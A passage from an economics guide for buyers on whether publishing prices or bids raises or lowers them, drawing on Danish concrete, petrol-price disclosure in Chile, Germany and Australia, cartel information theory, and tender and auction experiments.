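Laboratory evidence is also weaker than the algebra might suggest. Overgaard and Møllgaard summarise the experiments as showing that letting sellers discuss their intentions strongly helps them coordinate, while the effect of information about rivals' past behaviour is less clear. The 9 percent is therefore not a measurement, and the formula is best used to compare disclosures or to check whether a proposed restriction could plausibly matter.

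### Better-informed buyers

So far we have held buyers' knowledge fixed, but publication changes that too. Better-informed buyers can make collusion harder, because more of them will notice a price cut and switch to the seller that made it. If no buyer noticed, that seller would earn less from its existing customers and gain no new ones. Better information therefore raises both the deviation profit and T.

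Well-informed buyers also make the punishment for cheating worse. Once an agreement has collapsed, sellers compete harder for these buyers and earn less, which raises D. A seller may decide not to undercut a rival because the rival can easily win the customer back. Since the critical discount factor is T/(T + D), collusion becomes harder only if T grows proportionally more than D.

Either can happen with plausible numbers. Suppose the four sellers again each earn 25 from collusion, and their customers can't easily compare prices. In one market, many customers are loyal, so a cheat would earn 60 and competing sellers 15 each. T is then 35, D is 10 and the critical discount factor is 0.78. In another, a cheat would earn 40 and competing sellers 5 each, so T is 15, D is 20 and the critical discount factor is 0.43. If publication makes every buyer fully informed, both markets have a T of 75,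 a D of 25 and a critical discount factor of 0.75. Publication therefore makes collusion slightly easier in the first market and much harder in the second, even if sellers learn nothing from it.

Overgaard and Møllgaard read the theoretical work as suggesting that better-informed buyers are more likely to help competition when there are many sellers. They think complete transparency may not be best when there are two to five. They also report a consensus in the policy literature that informing buyers does more good than harm, particularly when sellers learn less from it than buyers do. A buyer usually can't measure T and D well enough to check this for a particular market, so the buyer is safer treating the benefit as likely than as certain.

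### Discounts that other customers can see

Published prices could also rise without any collusion. A seller may refuse a discount because its other customers would hear of it and ask for the same.

Suppose a concrete plant has costs of 350 kroner a cubic metre and charges its regular customers 450. A new contractor offers 400 for a six-cubic-metre load. If the price stays secret, the plant earns an extra 300 kroner by accepting. If the price becomes public and just one regular customer demands it for a load of the same size, the plant loses 300 kroner, which cancels the gain. A plant with forty regular customers would be foolish to accept if the price will become public. It doesn't need to consider what its rivals charge, as long as it has enough market power to charge different customers different prices.

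Stigler noticed something similar. He wrote that customers often reveal a discount to get other sellers to match it, but learn to keep quiet if each disclosure leads the seller to withdraw the offer. He was discussing colluding sellers, who withdraw an offer because rivals now know about it. The customer's experience is the same in either case, which is partly why the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

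If sellers are policing an agreement, a visible price cut should lead nearby rivals to cut their prices soon afterwards. If a seller instead fears that its other customers will demand the same discount, the cut should spread to those customers. That fear should also affect a local monopolist, which has no rivals to watch, and should be just as strong when the newsletter covers only some of the sellers in a region. The cleanest test would be a disclosure that reached only sellers or only customers. Invoices for each customer would be nearly as good, since they would show who lost a discount and when.

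On balance, the regional pattern in Denmark supports the view that the newsletter raised prices by helping sellers police an agreement. The newsletter showed customers the discounts of the Copenhagen plants it covered and of the isolated plants in Northern Jutland, just as it did for Aarhus plants, yet prices in those two regions rose much less than around Aarhus. The evidence isn't decisive, because Copenhagen plants outside the newsletter could go on giving secret discounts and so hold down everyone's prices, and the Northern Jutland plants had smaller discounts to withdraw.

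Price changes within Aarhus partly fit both explanations. Fear of other customers explains well why each plant's lowest prices rose towards its average, but not so well why the averages stayed high. A plant with idle mixers and lorries could have charged all its customers the same price and still won a great deal of work by charging slightly less than its neighbours. It most likely didn't because it expected them to respond. The published figures contain no clear example of rivals retaliating against a price cut, but this proves little, because when an agreement works there is no cheating to punish.

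The distinction affects whom a buyer should hide a price from. Hiding it from rival sellers makes it harder for them to police an agreement. A buyer can also protect a special discount by hiding it from the seller's other customers, though they would prefer to know. This may be worth doing even when there is only one seller or when the sellers already know one another's prices.

### Sellers who prefer to know less

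All of this assumes colluding sellers want as much information as they can get, but some cartels have behaved as if they did not. Members of a European graphite cartel passed a calculator round the table, and each secretly added its own sales to the total. From the final total, each member could work out its own market share but not the others'. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and a common plastic reported their figures to an intermediary, which returned only totals. These firms were already breaking the law, so legal caution doesn't easily explain why they hid their individual figures from each other.

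Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) argue in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that information helps sellers catch a cheat and fit the collusive price to market conditions, but that a seller can also use it to work out when and where cheating would be most profitable. They illustrate the danger with two sellers who must each take a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Without a weather forecast, one brings ice cream and the other umbrellas, and on average each earns half the monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever will sell that day and share a smaller profit.

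Their main theorem is about cartels that divide up territory. Each firm has a cost advantage in its home market and agrees to stay out of the others. The theorem needs some strong assumptions:

- A firm can always tell when a rival has entered its home market.
- It needs no information about other markets to set the best price at home.
- Firms know one another's costs, so they can punish an intruder as harshly as possible. (A variant of the result drops this assumption and adds others.)

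Under these conditions, details of rivals' prices and sales don't help firms police the agreement, because a firm already knows when a rival has intruded on its market. The details do let a would-be intruder pick the market where demand is strongest, so the better the firms' information, the more patient they have to be for the agreement to hold.

When information also helps with policing, the cartel may do best with a moderate amount. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, with two firms, better information helps a firm both detect intruders and see demand in the other firm's market. The critical discount factor is the same with no information as with perfect information, and lower in between.

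This is a serious objection to any rule that more information always helps sellers collude, but it does little to weaken the usual reading of the Danish case. Concrete makers around Aarhus sold to the same customers and had great trouble seeing one another's discounts, so the assumption that intrusion is obvious does not hold there. Sugaya and Wolitzky themselves cite the Danish study as a successful application of the conventional view. Their argument applies better to a ring of suppliers who each keep to their own town or agency. If the losing home supplier already knows it has lost the contract, publishing the price adds little to the ring's ability to police itself and may show its members which territory is worth invading.

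Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, ask what a cartel's adviser should tell its members. They have in mind firms such as RealPage, whose software collects data from competing American landlords and recommends rents. In their basic model, the sellers offer identical products and see one another's prices, so they can police an agreement perfectly. Only the adviser sees how strong demand is, and demand is independent from one period to the next. They also assume that expected profit at any given price depends only on the average demand the sellers expect.

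Cheating is most profitable in a boom, when there is the most business to steal and the future punishment is no worse than usual. If sellers know that demand is booming, they have to lower the collusive price to limit the temptation to cheat. The adviser can avoid this with a policy called upper censorship. The adviser reports demand truthfully when it is below some cutoff, and otherwise says only that demand is high. A seller who hears "high" can't tell a great boom from an ordinary good period, so it expects something in between and is less tempted than if it knew about the boom.

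Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, use a version with two sellers and two equally likely levels of demand, which is simple enough to work through. A monopolist would earn 25 in a boom and 9 in a slump. With a discount factor of 0.55, the sellers' best average joint profits come out as follows:

| What the adviser tells the sellers | Average joint profit per period |
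|---|---|
| The true level of demand | 11.6 |
| Nothing | 16.0 |
| "High" in every boom and about a third of slumps, otherwise "low" | 16.5 |

With full information, the sellers have to cut the price in booms until their joint profit is only about 14. Knowing nothing, they can always charge the best price for average demand. The selective policy does slightly better because it also lets them lower the price in most slumps. (Wang and Ye's simulated pricing algorithms reversed the theory's ranking of telling everything and telling nothing.)

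Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, in their basic model, selective disclosure by the adviser leads to higher prices at every level of demand than full disclosure would. Prices stop responding to demand once it passes the cutoff, and in moderately good periods they are higher than a fully informed monopolist would charge. The best disclosure policy for the cartel depends on the type of market. With differentiated products and linear demand, the cartel does best if its members know everything. With limits on capacity, the adviser may prefer to hide low demand instead. Sugaya and Wolitzky think the evidence on RealPage is consistent with their model, but they have no direct evidence that RealPage withheld data to stop landlords undercutting its recommendations. Its stated reason for withholding data appears to have been to reduce antitrust risk.

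Sellers in the 2026 model can already see every price, so the information that can hurt a cartel is about demand. There is no reason in the model to expect a cartel to suffer if a buyer publishes the prices it paid. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that, when demand is linear, the best policy for customers is to reveal only whether demand is above or below a cutoff, chosen so that news of high demand sets off a price war. A buyer's decision to publish the quantities it plans to order is therefore separate from its decision to publish past prices, and publishing quantities may make collusion harder even where publishing prices makes it easier.

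## Judging whether publication will raise or lower prices

In theory, publishing prices can raise or lower them, so the most useful evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule suddenly changed who could see prices. These are most convincing when the rule applied to some markets and not others, because prices in the other markets show roughly what would have happened without it. The Danish study had no such comparison, but several later studies did. Most of those are about petrol, which thousands of stations sell in almost identical form at prices anyone can record.

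### Two petrol websites with opposite results

In February 2012 the Chilean government ordered petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within fifteen minutes of any change at the pump. Drivers, station managers and the big fuel companies could all see the prices. The site covered the region around Santiago from 1 March and the whole country by July.

Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used this staggered start to compare stations already on the website with those not yet on it. He measured margins (the retail price less the refinery price and taxes) in six cities from 2010 to 2013. Disclosure raised margins by about 6.5 pesos a litre, or 9 percent. The percentage increase was similar at all four major brands, as one would expect if the website helped them coordinate.

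The increase was uneven, with margins rising about 12 percent in the poorest areas and falling about 4 percent in the richest. Luco also had data on where people were when they looked up prices on a smartphone app. People in richer areas searched more, and once he allowed for local searching, income no longer clearly explained the difference. He concludes that disclosure raised margins where few drivers looked at the prices and could lower them where many did. This finding is weaker than the average result, because he couldn't tell from the data whether a search came from a driver looking for cheap petrol or a station manager checking on a rival.

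The main doubt about the 9 percent increase is that the comparison lasted only a few months. From July 2012 every station was in the scheme, and the stations in the sample had joined in four regional groups. Anything else that reached those groups in the same order would look like an effect of the website. Luco found almost the same increase when he dropped all the data after August 2012, and between 8 and 11 percent when he left out any one city.

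Germany began a very similar scheme in September 2013. Every station had to report each price change immediately to a central database, which passed them free of charge to apps and websites. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compared German stations with French ones, giving most weight to the French stations and periods that best matched German prices before the change. Petrol prices fell by about 2.7 percent and diesel prices by about 1.8 percent. After five months the reductions settled at between 1 and 2 percent.

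These percentages can't be compared directly with Luco's 9 percent for Chile, because they are measured against the pump price rather than the margin. At an illustrative price of 1.50 euros a litre, 2.7 percent is about 4 cents. Montag puts the margin at around 10 cents a litre, so German stations initially lost a large part of it.

Petrol prices fell more than diesel prices, although the same stations sold both fuels and sellers' knowledge of one another was therefore the same for each. The difference may reflect what drivers already knew. Diesel drivers in Germany cover about twice as many kilometres a year as petrol drivers, so they had more reason to compare prices before the scheme began and less to learn from it.

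Studies disagree about whether German prices fell. *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline prices* (2016) compared 27 European countries and found that the scheme raised both petrol and diesel prices. Montag and colleagues compared weekly national prices in Germany and the other EU countries and found a fall. The disagreement between these two studies of national averages suggests that the result depends on the choice of countries and dates.

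The station-level comparison with France is more detailed, but it also has a weakness. Drivers reported the German prices through an app before the scheme, and stations reported them afterwards. If drivers mostly reported prices they found annoyingly high, the study would exaggerate the fall. The check with national prices doesn't depend on drivers' reports, so on balance a modest fall is likelier.

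Nearly the same website may have had opposite effects because German fuel companies already watched each other closely, as Montag and colleagues point out. The large ones required their stations to collect local rivals' prices several times a day, so they learned little from the database, while drivers learned a great deal. Within a year, 44 websites and app developers were passing the prices on.

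It is less clear that Chilean sellers had lacked information about each other's prices. Stations display their prices, and 89 percent of Chilean stations changed theirs only once a week, so a manager could have tracked nearby stations by driving past. The website may have been more useful to the parent companies, which could now follow every station in a region from one office. Nobody seems to have measured how much they knew beforehand. There is better evidence that drivers' use of the data mattered, because Luco could compare areas where drivers searched more with areas where they searched less.

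### Supermarket shelves and motorway signs

Publication can also help a low-price seller prove that its prices are low. Ater and Rigbi studied a rule that made Israeli supermarkets disclose their prices online. According to Luco's summary of their results, the differences between prices shrank sharply and quickly, but the level of prices fell only several months later. Montag and colleagues report that low-price chains used the new comparisons to make their advertising believable. Shoppers are more likely to believe a chain's claim to be the cheapest if an independent comparison confirms it. The delay is the main reason to be cautious about attributing the fall in prices to disclosure, because other things can change prices over several months.

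Drivers on an Italian motorway had no information about the stations ahead until new roadside signs listed the prices at the next four. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* (2018) reports that margins fell by 20 percent on average. Drivers could hardly avoid using the signs, whereas Chilean drivers had to know about a website and check it before setting out. But motorway drivers have unusually few alternatives and had unusually little information to begin with, so 20 percent is probably near the upper end of what a price comparison can achieve.

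The gap between high and low prices narrowed in both Aarhus and Germany. In Aarhus the lowest prices rose, while in Germany average prices fell by more than the lowest ones did, so drivers who had been paying too much benefited more than those who already shopped around.

### When one seller could no longer see the others' prices

In all these cases the sellers gained access to the same information. An Australian competition case shows what can happen when they don't.

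The company Informed Sources ran a platform on which Australia's five major petrol retailers shared the price at each of their stations, updated every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers had no access to the platform. In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission alleged that retailers in Melbourne were using it to propose price increases and to punish firms that didn't follow.

The case ended in December 2015 with two settlements. Informed Sources had to offer its data to app developers and researchers on reasonable commercial terms. Coles, a supermarket company with 22 percent of the Melbourne stations in the data, agreed to leave the platform when its contract expired in April 2016. It also agreed to stay off the platform and any similar service for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly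 rivals* (2026). The Commission welcomed this as an extremely positive step towards more competition.

Neither settlement worked as intended. The apps available to drivers barely changed. On the day the uploads stopped, Informed Sources began sending people out to write down Coles's prices by hand, and within two months they were covering 98 stations a day. The other four retailers could still see one another's prices and most of Coles's, but Coles could no longer see theirs.

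Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, used the platform's data to show that Coles's margin over the wholesale price afterwards rose by an average of 5.9 cents a litre and its rivals' by 3.4 cents.

Their explanation is that Coles could now hold a high price because it couldn't see enough to keep reacting to its rivals. A simple version of their model has two stations at opposite ends of a road, with drivers spread evenly between them. Suppose petrol costs each station 113 cents a litre, and driving the whole length of the road costs a motorist the equivalent of 8 cents a litre. (These numbers are illustrative.) The result then depends on whether one station has to commit itself first:

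1. If both can react equally fast, each charges 121 cents. They split the drivers equally, and each earns 4 cents per driver on the road.
2. Now suppose Coles must set its price first and stick to it for a while. The rival's most profitable reply is halfway between 121 cents and whatever Coles charges, so every cent that Coles adds brings the rival up by half a cent.
3. Knowing this, Coles does best to charge 125 cents, and the rival charges 123.
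4. Coles's share of drivers falls to 37.5 percent, but its profit rises slightly, to 4.5 cents per driver on the road. The rival's rises to 6.25 cents.

Coles couldn't have done this while it was on the platform. With its rival at 123 cents, it would have made more money by cutting its price to 122, and the rival would have expected the cut. Without the data, Coles could credibly promise to stay at 125.

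The Melbourne case is quite similar. Petrol prices there move in cycles, in which stations raise them sharply and then undercut each other for weeks until the margin has almost gone. After Coles left, it cut its prices much less often, and the average number of cuts per Coles station in the first tenth of a cycle fell from 1.7 to 0.5. Its rivals changed prices as often as before but in smaller steps. Coles's margin at the bottom of a cycle rose from nothing to about 5.5 cents.

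The share of surveyed Melbourne drivers who named Coles as their usual retailer fell from 44 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2017. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's daily profit rose by 4 percent and its competitors' by 38 to 77 percent. Together, the retailers earned about 33 million Australian dollars more a year, or about $24 for each Melbourne household with a car.

The study has no unaffected city to compare with Melbourne, because Coles left the platform nationwide and prices in Sydney changed in a similar way. It therefore relies on nothing else having changed at the time. That is plausible, since no retailers merged and oil prices were fairly stable. One slight problem is that Coles's prices diverged from its rivals' in March, a month before its contract expired, perhaps because it lost access to the data before it had to stop supplying its own.

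The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. The 5.9 and 3.4 cent figures are averages over the stages of a price cycle, adjusted for changes in wholesale cost. Plain averages for the ten months before and after the change show increases of 3.5 cents for Coles and 1.4 to 1.8 cents for the other four. The market shares come from surveys of fewer than 200 Melbourne drivers each, and the profit figures come from a model fitted to those shares. Three of the five economists disclose that they worked on the case, two for the Commission and one for 7-Eleven.

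*Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same team, looks at how the retailers began each round of increases. Every retailer wanted prices to go up, but the first to raise them lost customers until the others followed. In the paper's model, this is hardly a problem when every retailer can see all the others' prices, because one increase quickly sets off the rest. Removing a single firm from the information sharing doesn't help, since that firm can go first and rely on the others to notice. But if two sizeable firms can't see each other's prices, neither can count on the other to notice an increase, and if going first is expensive enough, nobody does. No authority has tried this remedy, so its effect remains a prediction.

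These results don't apply directly to a sealed tender. Coles gained from a high price because rivals saw it before choosing their own, whereas bidders in a sealed tender bid without seeing one another's prices. The case is closer to a market where sellers post prices and revise them often. But it shows that a rule that keeps information from one seller can raise prices, and that someone may find it profitable to collect the missing information.

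### How long the effect takes to appear

Sellers may need years to learn how to use published prices. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to tell the authorities each day what they would charge the next. Luco, citing earlier work by Byrne and de Roos, says the stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate effectively through this system. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) describes the last stage, a gradual three-year change in which the dominant firms experimented with prices until the others could see what to follow. Margins rose by about 3.5 cents a litre. The rule might well have looked harmless after a one-year trial.

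The German reductions also shrank after a few months, as the initial effect on drivers faded. A principal who publishes prices should expect to keep measuring the effect for much longer than a year, although neither case shows that an early benefit must turn into a loss.

### Six questions to ask before publishing

The cases suggest six questions about a market, and a "yes" to any of them is a warning that publication may raise prices. The table also gives the answers for concrete around Aarhus and German petrol, two markets where publication seems to have had opposite effects on prices.

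| Question | Support for asking it | Aarhus concrete, 1994 | German petrol, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were sellers' actual prices hidden from their rivals? | Evidence, mainly the contrast between these two markets | Yes, discounts were private | No, the big companies already checked rivals several times a day |
| Will few buyers use the figures? | Evidence from Chile, Germany and Italy | Probably, as contractors could already ring round | No, dozens of apps and websites carried them |
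| Do only a few sellers compete for each customer? | Mostly theory, with some evidence from Germany | Yes, three or four owners | In some places |
| Are the products nearly identical? | Theory alone | Yes | Yes |
| Can sellers respond quickly to a rival's price? | Theory, with mixed evidence | Yes, at the next quotation, once they know of it | Yes, within the day |
| Is it hard for new sellers to enter? | Theory, with indirect evidence from public contracts | Fairly, as an entrant needs a plant within lorry range | Fairly, as an entrant needs a site |

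The two questions that should count for most are whether rivals' prices were hidden and whether buyers will use the figures, because the answers determine who learns something new. Adding up the warnings would be a mistake, since German petrol has at least three and its prices probably fell. If sellers already know each other's prices and many buyers don't, publication is likely to help buyers even in a concentrated market. If the reverse is true, as in Aarhus, the answers to the remaining questions help to judge how much damage to expect.

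Chile is a harder test because it is unclear how much sellers knew before. The effect there depended mostly on how much buyers used the information, which varied by neighbourhood. Research elsewhere gives mixed support for the importance of informed buyers. Luco mentions two studies of whether South Korean petrol prices were lower where more people had smartphones, which reached opposite conclusions. Erdemli (2025) models a retail fuel market in which the major brands coordinated both before and after a transparency policy. Margins fell as more consumers became informed, but the extent of the coordination hardly changed, so informed buyers can apparently make collusion less profitable without ending it.

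The evidence that the number of sellers affects whether publication lowers prices is weaker than its place in competition policy suggests. In Germany, stations with no rival within five kilometres cut their prices least, and reductions were somewhat larger where there were more competitors. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026), the published version of the German study, lists a high number of sellers among the conditions that favour lower prices. In Chile, the number of nearby competitors made no clear difference. None of these studies varied the number of sellers experimentally, and areas with many stations also differ in other ways from areas with few.

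The cases all concern goods that are much the same whoever sells them, so they provide almost no evidence of how product similarity changes the effect of publication on prices. The usual argument is that sellers whose products differ find it harder to agree on prices and to tell whether a rival has undercut them, although they may still sustain a modest price increase.

Prices rose when Coles became slower to respond, even though a longer detection lag should make collusion harder. In Germany, petrol stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day by 2026, and a new rule centred on 12 o'clock was meant to make prices more predictable. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after and found that searching became simpler but average margins rose. Two weeks is very short, especially at a time of high energy costs, and the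 rule concerned the timing of prices, not their disclosure. Still, it would be unwise to assume that prices will fall if sellers respond more slowly.

According to the OECD, sellers are less likely to coordinate when barriers to entry are low, when orders are large and irregular, or when one seller is known for refusing to go along with the others. The European study of public contracts fits the point about entry, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in prices came from the new suppliers.

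One weakness of giving the first two questions the most weight is that the weighting comes from the same few cases it is supposed to explain. Most of these cases are about petrol, and all involve many small buyers. The questions are a reasonable way to organise a decision, but nobody has tested whether they predict the result of a new disclosure.

A buyer can learn something about both of the main questions before publishing anything. It can ask several losing bidders, separately, how far they think they were from the winning price. If their guesses are accurate, the price was not much of a secret, although a bidder that hopes for more disclosure has a reason to claim ignorance. It can also ask other buyers when they could next change supplier and what they would do with the figures. Buyers tied into five-year contracts may be unable to act on the prices, while their suppliers can use them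 in the next bid.

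## Choosing what to reveal about bids and winners

In a sealed tender, each firm submits a price without seeing the others, the lowest acceptable bid wins, and afterwards only the buyer knows all the bids. Bidders therefore depend much more on the buyer to learn their rivals' prices than petrol stations depend on a regulator, because stations can read one another's signs. Where the law allows a choice, the buyer can disclose everything, almost nothing or something in between.

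The table lists the rules from most to least open. It shows what each rule would reveal to a ring of four suppliers who have agreed to take turns winning while the other three bid high.

| What the buyer discloses | What the ring learns |
|---|---|
| All bids, with names | Who won, at what price, and whether each loser bid as high as it had promised |
| All bids, without names | The same prices, and often the names by deduction |
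| The winning bid and the winner | Whether the right firm won at the agreed price |
| The winner only | Whether the right firm won |
| To each bidder, only its own result (minimal disclosure) | The firm whose turn it was learns whether it won |

Public bodies already differ in how much they reveal. *Should Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2010) reports that US procurement generally requires full disclosure of bidders and bids, while auctions of mineral rights on US government land reveal only the winner's name. London's tenders for bus routes reveal the winner and the winning bid. Some online purchasing platforms let the buyer decide.

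Full disclosure with names amounts to the public bid opening that Stigler considered ideal for catching price-cutters. Sellers no longer have to infer a rival's discount from lost orders, because they can see what each firm bid. Every price cut is visible at once, even if it fails to win the contract.

Removing bidders' names may not hide much from a ring. Suppose the firm whose turn it is to win has agreed to bid 400, and the others have agreed to bid 410, 420 and 430. If the buyer publishes unnamed bids of 390, 400, 410 and 430, every member can see that the firm assigned 420 has cheated.

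### Suppliers who hide a low cost

Published bids can also raise prices when no ring exists. Bergemann and Hörner (2018), in *Should First-Price Auctions Be Transparent?*, model an endless series of auctions in which the same bidders compete and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each bidder's value for the item is either high or low, never changes, and is unknown to the other bidders. They compare three disclosure rules: all bids are public, only the winner's bid is public, or each bidder learns only whether it won.

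The model describes sales auctions, so a buyer has to reverse it. A bidder with a high value becomes a supplier with a low cost, and a high bid becomes a low price.

Suppose four suppliers compete for the same job every quarter. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be 300 or 400, and only that supplier knows which. In a single competitive tender, a high-cost supplier would bid 400 and a low-cost one would bid somewhat less. A low-cost supplier's expected profit is 12.5, which is 100 times the one-in-eight chance that all three rivals have high costs. The buyer pays about 331 on average.

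Suppose that all four always bid 400, whatever their costs, and the buyer breaks the tie by drawing lots. Economists call this pooling, because different types of bidder behave identically and their bids reveal nothing about them. A low-cost supplier wins a quarter of the tenders and makes an average of 25 per tender, twice its competitive profit. The buyer pays 400 every time. Pooling is also wasteful because a high-cost supplier often does the job when a cheaper one was available. The average cost of the work is 350, compared with about 306 if the cheapest supplier always won.

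If the buyer publishes all the bids, pooling can last for the following reasons:

1. A low-cost supplier that bids 399 wins for certain and makes 99 this quarter.
2. Its rivals see the bid and conclude that its cost must be 300, since a high-cost supplier would lose money at 399.
3. If any rival also has a low cost, the two sooner or later find each other out and compete the price down to 300, where neither makes a profit.
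4. The supplier that undercut therefore keeps a good profit only if all three rivals have high costs. That one-in-eight chance is worth roughly 12.5 a tender, so a patient supplier would rather stay in the pool and make 25.

Under minimal disclosure, step 2 fails. The supplier bids 399 and wins, and the other three learn only that they lost, which happens to each of them in three tenders out of four anyway. They infer nothing about its costs, so it can do the same next quarter. Every low-cost supplier can do this, so the suppliers cannot sustain the pool. Bergemann and Hörner prove that bidders cannot pool under minimal disclosure, however patient they are, provided that they base their bids only on what they believe about one another.

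They also construct an equilibrium in which low-cost suppliers always bid below high-cost ones, so a supplier with the lowest cost always gets the job, which is what they mean by an efficient result. The winner of the first tender then cautiously raises its price to find out how much it can charge. Low-cost losers keep their bids constant and wait for the winner's price to rise past theirs. When the winner loses, two suppliers know that they both have low costs, and from then on the price is 300. As the suppliers become more patient, the buyer's average payment approaches the 331 of a single competitive tender.

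A buyer who discloses as little as possible may therefore see the incumbent's price rise gradually from one tender to the next. In this model, the increase comes from the supplier exploring the market on its own and isn't a sign of collusion.

Publishing only the winning bid has a less certain effect. In the 2010 version of the paper, this rule can still lead to pooling, but it can also lead to an equilibrium almost as good for the buyer as the one under minimal disclosure. When all bids are public and pooling is possible, the good equilibrium no longer exists. In the model, a buyer therefore has more reason to withhold the losing bids than the winning one.

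Several of the assumptions are restrictive. The bidders never change, each can have only one of two values, and those values last forever. The losers also attribute every loss to chance, which is reasonable at first. But a supplier in a fair draw among four has only a 0.3 percent chance of losing twenty times in a row, so a real supplier would presumably become suspicious well before then. Secrecy therefore gives more protection to a supplier that undercuts occasionally than to one that does so every time.

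Minimal disclosure isn't always best, even in theory. Bergemann and Hörner cite a 2007 paper by Tu on a sequence of just two auctions. The seller earned most by announcing only the winning bid, less by announcing all the bids, and least by telling bidders only whether they had won.

### Losing bids in the laboratory

Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2002) ran an experiment in which suppliers had no private costs. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters matched each player at random with one of eleven others. Both players bid a whole number from 2 to 100, and the lower bidder won and earned the amount of their bid. Each player does better by bidding slightly less than they expect the other to bid, so in theory both should end up bidding 2. After each round, the experimenters announced all the bids, only the winning bids or no bids.

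Dufwenberg and Gneezy (1999) report in their working paper *Procurement and Information Feedback* that prices stayed above the theoretical level when players learned the losing bids, but fell towards that level when they did not.

Because players were paired at random, each had only a one-in-eleven chance of meeting the same opponent in the next round, so retaliation against a known rival can't explain the higher prices. Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that players were signalling. A player who bids 90 will probably lose, but if everyone sees the bid, some may bid higher next time. If the experimenters announce only winning bids, nobody sees the signal, so there is no point in sending it.

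The pairing still allows some kinds of retaliation, because twelve people who keep meeting can all start competing after seeing a few low bids. The game is also much simpler than a real tender, with two bidders and no costs, so it is better evidence that revealing losing bids can raise prices than of how much prices would rise.

Ockenfels and Selten found a similar effect in experiments where bidders did have private values. Sellers earned less when bidders learned the losing bids. The explanation is that people adjust their bids towards whatever would have served them better last time, which requires neither signalling nor collusion. A supplier that wins at 350 and then learns that the next bid was 390 sees that it could have charged almost 40 more, so it will probably bid higher next time. If it never learns the second-lowest bid, it doesn't have this reason to raise its own.

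Revealing the winning bid may have the opposite effect, because a losing supplier may realise that it could have bid less and still made a profit. Selten and Neugebauer (2003) had people bid against a computer in 100 auctions under three feedback rules. Their results suggest that revealing only the winning bid may make people compete harder. Because the computer could not collude, the experiment isolates how one person responds to feedback. It can't show whether people would still compete harder against real rivals, who could use the winning price to police one another.

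These experimental results agree with the theory. A buyer has good reason to withhold losing bids from repeat bidders, but a weaker and less certain reason to withhold the winning price.

### Hiding the winner's name

Buyers can also publish the price but not the winner's name, and a rare field experiment at Dutch flower auctions tested the effect of doing so. The price on a large clock starts high and falls until a bidder presses a button. That bidder takes as many units as it wants, and the clock restarts for the rest of the lot. The auctions handle about 125,000 sales a day, and the screen traditionally showed the winner's identification number after each one.

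In *Information Transparency in B2B Auction Markets*, Lu, Gupta and colleagues (2017) removed the number from one chrysanthemum clock for three weeks in November and December 2012. They picked the site at random from six and compared it with another about 60 kilometres away, where the numbers stayed on the screen. Their data cover 31,848 sales of one type of chrysanthemum over eight weeks.

Average prices rose by about 18 percent at the site without the numbers and 11 percent at the other. After allowing for differences in quality, grower and day of the week, Lu and colleagues estimate that hiding the winner raised prices by about 6 percent. The effect disappeared when the site showed the numbers again. They estimate that an effect of this kind would be worth 20 million euros a year for chrysanthemums alone, on a turnover of 300 million. The bidders here are buying, so a higher price means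 they competed harder, which in a tender would mean a lower price for the buyer.

The evidence suggests that hiding the winner's identity raised prices by preventing bidders from copying competitors, rather than by disrupting collusion. Lu and colleagues identified 59 bidders at the experimental site who might have been taking turns, and found no sign that their prices had risen more than other bidders' prices. They also identified 58 bidders who seemed to follow particular competitors. As a result of the change, these bidders paid about 5 percent more than the others did. Bidders have only seconds to decide, so it is sensible to copy a competitor who knows the market, but they can't do this when they can't see who bought what.

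This test can't rule out collusion. Lu and colleagues picked out both groups partly by how their behaviour changed during the experiment, so the groups may contain many people who were neither colluding nor copying. The main result is more secure, though it depends on comparing just two sites, and anything else that raised prices at one of them in those three weeks would look like an effect of hiding names. Prices at the two sites had moved in parallel beforehand, which helps.

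A supplier preparing an annual bid has weeks to think and less need to copy anyone. It can also often find out who won by seeing whose staff do the work. The 6 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a buyer would save by leaving the winner's name off an award notice. But the experiment does show that names can affect prices even when the prices are public. The final version of the article appeared in *Management Science* as *Information Transparency in Business-to-Business Auction Markets*.

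### When disclosure makes bidders bolder

There is also a respectable theoretical argument for telling bidders more. A supplier pricing an unfamiliar job worries that it will win only because it has underestimated the cost, so it adds a safety margin. If it can see what other suppliers think the job will cost, it may worry less and bid lower. Economists call the general idea the linkage principle, and Lu and colleagues trace it to a 1982 article by Milgrom and Weber.

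Lu and colleagues list eight empirical studies that bear on this principle, and four of them support it. One of the four that don't, *An Experimental Study of Information Revelation Policies in Sequential Auctions*, tested a series of procurement auctions in which suppliers had private costs. Publishing all the bids between auctions helps a supplier learn about its rivals, but also gives it a reason to disguise its own costs. According to Lu and colleagues, whether full disclosure was better for the buyer depended on how competitive the bidders thought the market was.

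Most of this evidence compares open bidding with sealed bidding, so it concerns what bidders see while they can still change their offers. A manager at FreeMarkets, an online purchasing platform, claimed in 2000 that prices fell when suppliers could see each other's bids. That may well be true during a live auction, where a supplier can respond to a low bid by bidding lower, but after an award the supplier can respond only in the next tender.

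The linkage principle therefore matters most for a buyer that repeatedly buys something new whose cost nobody knows well. It offers little reason to publish losing bids for ready-mixed concrete, since every producer already knows what a lorry-load costs.

### Four suppliers taking turns

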